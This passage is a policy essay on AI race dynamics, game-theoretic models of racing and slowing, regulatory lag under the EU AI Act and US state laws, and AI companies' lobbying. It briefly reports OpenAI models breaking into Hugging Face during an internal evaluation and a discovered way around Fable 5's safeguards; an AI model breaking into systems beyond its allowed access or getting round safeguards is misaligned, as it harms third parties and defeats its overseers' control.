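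This variation is close to the actual proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The promise makes his plan easier for American companies to accept, but if no company loses its commercial advantage, the leaders stay in front. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks the other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, though he still considers Amodei mostly honest.

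Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose companies are behind according to Alberto, also expressed support for the plan. This is some evidence that the danger is more than a pretext used by the leading companies, but it is fairly weak, because public support commits a company to little and one that is behind may hope to catch up during a slowdown. A rule that held back only the most capable models until competitors caught up would be a better test of the leaders' motives, because they would lose their lead. However, a leading American company could reasonably object if the competitors catching up were Chinese.

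### Racing to the precipice

In the best-known model of an AI race, the danger depends on how much care the competitors take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1 can beat a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 by choosing a safety level of 0.2. It scores 0.8 against the other team's 0.6, but its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

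A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable any of them is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε without gaining anything. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams settle there, or at full safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers *s*, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so the added risk matters less to it.

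Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2, so that teams can differ more in capability than in safety.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that learns it is weak will take more risk to compensate. A leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so a narrow lead makes the winner more reckless. Reducing enmity (*e*) to 0.5 lowers the risk with five teams that lack this information from 60% to 20%.

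There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race. When both enmity and μ are low, the race can also be safer if all teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. The race has a single finish line, while the companies release one AI system after another and may continue indefinitely. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so an accident can happen before anyone has won the race or put the product on sale. The model also treats safety only as something that slows a team down, although customers will pay for reliability. Finally, it sets enmity at the same level between all teams, whereas Google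 owns a large stake in Anthropic and would profit from its success.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally, leaving them all with nothing. That describes human extinction well enough. But a large cyberattack might mostly harm people outside the industry and leave the companies in business. Those companies would then have even less reason to be careful than the teams in the model. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, and its more useful result is that competitors who all dislike disaster can still choose a high risk of it.

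### Whether slowing alone reduces the danger

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, but a real company can watch its rivals and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can do this continuously. In this model, safety research advances at a steady pace, more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

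If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. If it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. In between, racing and slowing down are both equilibria. In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, a firm has a small lead and safety research exactly keeps up. The firm earns 0.345 for each unit of its current profit if it races at once, and 0.340 if it slows until its rival catches up and the rival never slows. The same formulas give about 0.370 if the rival joins the slowdown after catching up. The leader therefore loses about 1.5% by slowing alone and gains about 7% if the rival follows, so its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do.

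This middle range matches what Hassabis and Amodei said in January. But in this model, a company that believes the danger is very high should slow down somewhat even if its rival does not, so the rival is only a limited excuse for racing. The model assumes that firms care only about profit. A company that also cared about the public would have more reason to slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that players may race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The two-company game can show how this might happen if a disaster subtracts 10 from both companies' original payoffs whenever either races. If B slows, A now gets −6 by racing and 3 by slowing, so it slows. But if B races, A gets −9 by racing and −10 by slowing, so it races too. Mutual slowing is now an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one however large the disaster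 is, because a company that slows alone still suffers the disaster. A legal penalty works better because it applies only to a company that races.

The disagreement seems to depend on whether one company's restraint makes disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable firm determines the level of danger, so a clear leader can reduce it by slowing down. If two companies are level, neither can reduce it much while the other continues. "We cannot slow down alone" is therefore a better excuse for a company in a close race than for one with a comfortable lead, and a company that boasts to investors about its lead weakens its own case for not slowing down.

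### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, look for ways out of the race. They conclude that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so, gains a lot when everyone is careful, loses little when others don't cooperate, gains little by cheating, and would be badly hurt if everyone raced.

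Trust alone is not enough in the original game, because even a company that is certain its rival will slow gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. Suppose instead that customers deserted a reckless company, so that a lone racer got 2. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is then worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so the company should slow if it thinks *p* is greater than one half. Trust matters once something has reduced the reward for racing alone, and Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers have already done this in older industries such as pharmaceuticals. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have more reason to cooperate than in the one-off game, because they can retaliate later.

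OpenAI cited two of these considerations in its essay of 30 November. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company said that shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from being at a competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. A law could reduce what a careful company loses and give it grounds to trust that others are following similar standards.

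Outside monitoring could help rival firms trust each other even before there is a law. In an extension of their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its internal progress until it deploys a model. The longer progress stays hidden, the more attractive cheating becomes, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay. This is consistent with Armstrong's result that information makes a race more dangerous, because Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are before making their only choice, whereas these firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond.

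Better monitoring can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is irreversible and finds that a firm that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first eliminate the chance of an early stop and restore it only when detection becomes faster still.

Altman said in September that AI companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before giving the public more confidence in their safety. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By that standard, competition can excuse a company for slowing less than it would like, but not for training or releasing a model it considers too dangerous.

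### Others will build it anyway

The game explains why a company that is already racing does not slow down alone, but not why people who fear the technology joined the race. In his November essay, Amodei answers that a careful company at the front can leave the world safer than it would be without that company. His argument depends on several premises.

One premise of the case for racing is that others will build powerful AI anyway. This is very plausible, since several American companies and Chinese laboratories are trying. But a single company can still affect when the technology arrives, which is what pacing aims to do. If Alberto is right that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier, either of them could delay the most capable models somewhat. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger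 if developers used it to improve alignment. The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company can cite the others as its reason for continuing.

Another premise is that some of the others would be less careful. Under Armstrong's assumptions, the outcome depends only on how safe the winning team is, so replacing a reckless winner with a careful one would help a great deal. But the careful team has to win, and its entry gives the others one more competitor to fear. In the example where no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, adding a third team raises the risk from 0% to 33%. The model treats all teams as alike, so it cannot show whether an unusually careful newcomer would do more good than harm. That depends on how much more careful the newcomer is, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

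### The argument from China

The companies also argue that some of their competitors answer to authoritarian governments. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI could put it in those governments' hands. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not win the AI race. President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. China's Global Times described the same proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

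*Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines a more extreme argument, that a country, usually the United States, should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). On this view, the country should avoid any rule that slows its own developers and should try to slow its competitors. Amodei agrees with slowing competitors, since he favours export controls on chips, but he disagrees with avoiding rules at home and asks for a law that would slow American companies.

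His own proposal therefore shows that he thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz agrees, writing on thezvi that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the country has other ways to restrain China. He is more confident than Amodei about the size of the lead. It remains uncertain how much the United States could slow down. A lead of about four months, Mozilla's estimate for closed American models over open-weight ones, might cover a delay of several weeks, but a year's delay would need either China's cooperation or controls that slowed China too.

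Even if China is close behind, the argument explains only why the United States should stay ahead. It gives Anthropic no reason to stay ahead of OpenAI, or Google to catch up with either, because any of them could keep the United States in the lead. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. If the answer is no, China is not the main obstacle, and the real disagreement is about the benefits of AI and whether anyone can build it safely.

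### The race to the top

The last premise is that a leading company can raise other companies' standards. Amodei calls this the race to the top. Other companies can copy a safety technique once Anthropic publishes it, and they may match a responsible practice that attracts good recruits. Detailed risk reports also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that by "race to the top" he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

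Amodei admits to "a real tension" in this strategy. He writes that a company can set an example more effectively when it is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that releases a better model gives its competitors a reason to hurry, whatever safety practices come with it. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. The case for leading therefore depends on how much influence the extra lead adds and how much it speeds everyone up. He doesn't estimate either, though he says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

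Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example is too weak. He argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards its safety practices, which he considers "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, competitors could match those practices completely and the industry would still be unsafe, and the danger would arrive sooner. In response to Amodei's admission about position, he argues that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would recognise this.

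A defender could reply that an inadequate standard is better than none, and that companies may raise it as they learn. This is a fair reply to the complaint about standards, but it does not address the acceleration. A practice that removes half the danger does not make up for a race that leaves too little time to deal with the other half.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He also complains that the company currently winning the race has proposed rules that all benefit it, and that it will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf was writing in September, when he thought Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. That criticism has lost much of its force because Amodei's November proposal asks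 for binding law.

The share sale is weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than Karpf suggests. A company that sincerely believed it had to stay at the front would need enormous sums for computing, and selling shares is an ordinary way to raise them. But Anthropic chose the purchase commitments that make it depend on rapid growth, so it is partly responsible for how much it would now lose if it slowed down and its competitors did not.

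## Why rules arrive later than the systems they cover

Regulatory lag, which academics also call the pacing problem, is the time between the arrival of a technology and the enforcement of rules for it. A company that races until a law stops it will race throughout this lag. Someone in government first has to notice a risk, and a legislature has to pass a law. Technical experts then usually write standards that turn the law's general words into requirements an engineer can check, and a regulator has to enforce the result.

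Regulators rely heavily on AI companies to notice risks, because signs of trouble tend to appear inside the companies first. The EU's AI Act therefore requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that it is unclear which incidents developers must report, and argues that a broader reading of the duty would keep regulators better informed.

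### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is so hard to regulate a technology at the right time. When the technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A government in 1910 could easily have kept cars out of city centres, but few people then foresaw smog or suburbs built around driving. Collingridge preferred decisions that people could easily correct once they learned more. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

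The dilemma applies differently to hosted and open-weight models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so the obstacle to late control is mostly commercial. Anthropic complained that the government had made it recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any control has to come before release, when the government knows least about the model.

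### From proposal to enforcement in Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

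The Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Three percent of the revenue OpenAI reportedly expects for 2026 would be about $1 billion. The Commission gained these powers more than five years after the proposal and a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

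Enforcement also needs staff. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wanted 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

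The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

Much of this delay arose at the standards stage. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft technical standards. Their joint committee includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the law, unless they can show otherwise.

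CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the technical standards for the EU's AI Act by August 2025, as Adam Leon Smith reported in his newsletter, but they moved the date to 2026. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the drafting. Some drafters objected that the faster process would seriously harm the work, according to the law firm CMS. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later gave April 2027 as the expected date for several of the standards. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

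The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed delays in setting standards and creating national authorities. The amendment took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. Changing dates is much easier than writing a whole law, but the amendment also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, from 2 December 2026. The EU can evidently act fairly quickly on a narrow question when enough legislators agree.

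### New York, Illinois and California

American states have moved faster, mostly with simpler rules. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

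Illinois has gone further by requiring frontier developers to hire independent auditors, but the requirement had not yet taken effect when *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) described it on 2 December 2026. California was much quicker with its transparency law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

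| Rules and models | Dates | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| AI Act: proposal to main high-risk duties | April 2021 to December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| RAISE Act: passage to duties | June 2025 to January 2027 | about 1 year 6 months |
| SB 53: signature to duties | September 2025 to January 2026 | 3 months |
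| OpenAI: GPT-4 to GPT-5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | 1 year 1 month |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra | July to September 2026 | 2 months |

A legislature does not need a new law for every model release, because a duty to report incidents applies to future models as well as current ones. Comparing the time it takes to pass a law with the time between releases therefore makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Release intervals matter more for technical standards and tests. A test for one dangerous ability may be of little use by the time a regulator can require it, because newer models may all pass it easily or be dangerous in some other way.

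### When early rules are badly aimed

Some delay may be worthwhile. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, defends Anthropic's earlier preference for modest laws. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might escape human control, but did not know exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law could have created pointless work and missed the main risks. He therefore favoured transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures and tests and reporting serious incidents, so that legislators could use the evidence to write more precise laws later.

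Amodei now thinks it is time for those laws. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, in his view, showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He wants qualified outsiders to test models above a computing threshold for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. He would save harsher measures for AI that threatened humanity as a whole.

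He uses Anthropic's own safety policy as an example of poorly targeted rules. When a company fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models, he writes, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. Outsiders cannot check the 95% figure, which looks more like an impression than a measurement, but the general point is plausible. The AI Act's first draft overlooked the kind of system that soon mattered most, and the International Center for Law & Economics describes a similar mismatch in American medicine, where regulators apply an approval process designed for fixed devices to diagnostic software that keeps learning.

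These examples count against detailed requirements more than against early law in general. Legislators can give an agency the power to inspect models and demand documents without guessing which danger will come first. Such a law can still be intrusive or waste money, but the agency can change what it looks for as it learns.

### Whether slow regulators mean that companies must lead

Amodei's account can support the broader argument that companies must lead because regulators are slow and the companies know most about AI. That argument is weaker than it looks. Amodei does not go that far himself, since he wants government to have the power to block models, but companies that set their own rules in the meantime need some argument of this kind.

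Companies know the most about their own models, partly because they decide what to disclose. A law can change that, as the AI Act does by giving the Commission access to models. Outsiders can also find problems that a developer has missed or thinks unimportant. Amazon's researchers reportedly found the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 that led the US government to act in June. Even when a company knows more than anyone else, that is a reason for it to advise and disclose, and someone else could still make the decision.

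Companies also help set the pace that regulators have to match. Amodei describes AI's progress as an exponential and cites scaling laws, which predict how a model's abilities grow with the computing power used to train it. But that computing power grows because companies such as Anthropic choose to buy more of it. The usual reply is that competitors would carry on even if one company slowed down, which is a reason to bind all of them but gives none of them a special claim to write the rules.

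Lobbying can make the lag longer. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), technology companies pressed Hochul hard over the RAISE Act, which led her to soften it. The final version came nine months after the legislature first passed the bill. In Europe, *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, asked for another 24 months before the high-risk duties applied. The complaint was reasonable, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards meant to guide them. The main high-risk duties were eventually postponed by 16 months. It is unclear how much of that the lobbying caused, since the standards were late. But people from industry also help draft the standards, so the industry has some influence over the delay it cites when asking for more time.

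Following the advice to wait can also leave too little time to legislate. In 2024 Amodei thought it too early for prescriptive laws, and in June 2026 he worried that policymakers' early actions were at least a year out of step with AI. Taken at face value, these statements leave roughly a year between too early and too late. The RAISE Act took about a year and a half from passage to its first duties, and the AI Act took far longer. If a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement and legislators start only when the danger is obvious, the public goes without the law's protection for those three years. Legislators therefore have to start while the evidence is incomplete and write a law they can correct.

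### What Washington did without a new law

The US government can act much faster without Congress. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which companies could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licences.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

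The two sides gave very different reasons for the order. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

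The White House then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback on them. About 20 approved partners got the model first. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July after more government testing. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally correct, but OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse when a competitor had just lost its two newest models.

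AI executives had backed Trump partly because he promised less regulation, but some now wanted formal rules. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays a Politico report in which one unnamed executive complained of a "de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas, who handles public policy for an association of software companies, wanted a formal process instead of one-off licences. Others told Politico that companies were afraid to push for clarity because the government might retaliate. A business that must get approval anyway will usually want to know the criteria, so these requests for regulation are easy to explain without any special fear of AI.

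Legal scholars had broader objections. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal authority was plausible, but wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cast more doubt on that authority. Export rules cover the release of a technology to a foreigner, but Fable users receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had long treated similar access to cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in specific countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from all countries.

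Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, complained that the public learned of the order from Anthropic and that developers could not have planned for it. He also asked why competitors with similar models did not receive similar letters. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the effect on allies such as the EU, which lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it in early June.

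Informal control also makes conflicts of interest harder to see. Amazon, which reportedly raised the alarm about Fable, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions while the government tested its model. Both companies may have given honest and useful advice, but without published criteria or a public record, outsiders could not judge whether the decisions reflected the evidence or the interests of the companies that supplied it.

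### Ways to shorten the lag

An agency with standing powers over frontier AI could respond to a new danger without waiting for a new law. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that the government has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes, as it did with export controls in June. Such an agency could also learn about problems sooner because it would employ people to look for them.

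LawAI assumes that an agency will need years to develop the necessary capacity, and concludes that governments cannot wait for the most powerful systems to appear before they start building it. The EU AI Office already has broad legal powers, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An agency without its own staff will rely on the companies for expertise, which recreates the conflict of interest.

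Legislators could also let a regulator update the thresholds that determine which models a law covers. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for its strictest duties on models, and the Commission can change that number without a new Act. Updating the threshold would address Sacks's complaint that a fixed one eventually covers developers far behind the leaders.

Raising the threshold can let capable models escape the law, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations in 2026 would then take about 10²⁶ in 2028. If the regulator had meanwhile raised the threshold to 10²⁷ to keep up with the leaders, the law would no longer cover a model as capable as today's best. A regulator would need to look at what models can do as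 well as how much computing went into them. Every revision would also give companies another chance to lobby.

A rule that makes a developer wait for a safety check before releasing a model gives the developer good reason to hand over its test results promptly, because it loses money each day it waits. If the company can release the model before the check, it gains from every month the regulator takes. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year. Each day of waiting would cost about $14 million in revenue, and a 30-day wait would cost about $410 million. The 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes would cost two or three times as much.

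Those costs also put pressure on the agency. A company losing $14 million a day will press for quick approval, and legislators may blame the agency for holding up a useful product. The law therefore has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. An understaffed agency will let unchecked models through if companies may release them once the deadline passes, but if companies must keep waiting, the staff shortage could delay safe models for months. The rule also has to apply before risky internal tests, since a check just before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

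Of these measures, a mandatory wait does the most to change the companies' interest in delay, but its effectiveness depends on how well reviewers check the models. An updatable threshold would help keep the reviewers' workload manageable, since the AI Office's few dozen safety staff could not carefully examine every model in Europe.

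## What AI companies have asked for and what they have opposed

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to revoke licences. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority for such models, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grew each year. But it wanted no licences or audits for models below a high threshold, and it considered the risks of the AI systems then on sale similar to those of other internet technologies.

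Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials for lighter duties in the AI Act, which would cover products the company was already selling. OpenAI had argued in a September 2022 paper that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not high-risk in itself. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

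These positions are consistent if future models are much more dangerous than present ones. They also required very little of OpenAI, because the strict rules applied only to systems nobody had built, while products already on sale fell under the lenient ones. An interview study by Wei and colleagues cites press reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company's response to a bill is a better guide to what it will accept than its speeches are, because a bill specifies who must do what.

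### Positions on named bills

California's SB 1047, the first major American test of AI companies' positions on regulation, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta was particularly worried about the bill's effect on open models. Anthropic had asked for amendments in July, including limits on enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

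California's next attempt, SB 53, required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. It left out the earlier bill's audits and new liability. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of its own. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article that June, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. He wanted a federal transparency standard, and warned that the ban would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to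 Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Republican leaders then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, Kleinman criticised them for using unrelated legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year.

A dash in the table below leaves a point open and does not mean that the company had no position.

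| Measure | Binding content | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Evaluation, security, incident reports | Sought lighter duties | — | Asked in 2021, before these rules were drafted, for the Act to leave out open-source software, according to Yew and Judge | — | In force |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety protocols, shutdown ability, audits, state lawsuits | Opposed | Qualified support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Vetoed |
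| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, Congress, 2025 | Stops states from regulating AI | Had asked for preemption | Opposed | Had asked for preemption | — | Removed by the Senate |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Wanted federal or EU compliance to count | Supported | — | — | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Published frameworks, incident reports | Supported the softened version | Supported | — | — | Law |
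| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Independent audits | — | Supported | — | — | Law |
| SB 813, California, as introduced in 2025 | Voluntary certification by private bodies, with a defence in court | — | — | — | — | — |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But while New York's RAISE Act was before Governor Hochul, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad. OpenAI expressed support for the act in December 2025, after Hochul had secured changes to it.

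Most of these laws required the leading developers to do little that was new. In his 2025 article, Amodei said that Anthropic already published its testing policies and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar ones. He wanted a law because it could stop a competitor from abandoning the practice later. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law so that they avoid further spending while their competitors have to catch up. SB 315 is a partial exception because its independent audits add a new duty, but even a $20 million audit would be a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue.

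As introduced, SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and then use it as a defence against some lawsuits. A company's position on the bill would help show whether it wanted safety checks or legal protection, but the bill's row in the table has gaps.

### Anthropic's federal bill

In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, which went well beyond President Trump's voluntary scheme, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that the accompanying framework covered only developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. If a bill includes the financial condition, it would largely address David Sacks's complaint that the computing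 threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley.

The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was weaker. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relays Politico's account of the text. The government could block a model only to avert a foreseeable and imminent disaster, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order, and no other agency could stop the model. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the state laws Anthropic had supported.

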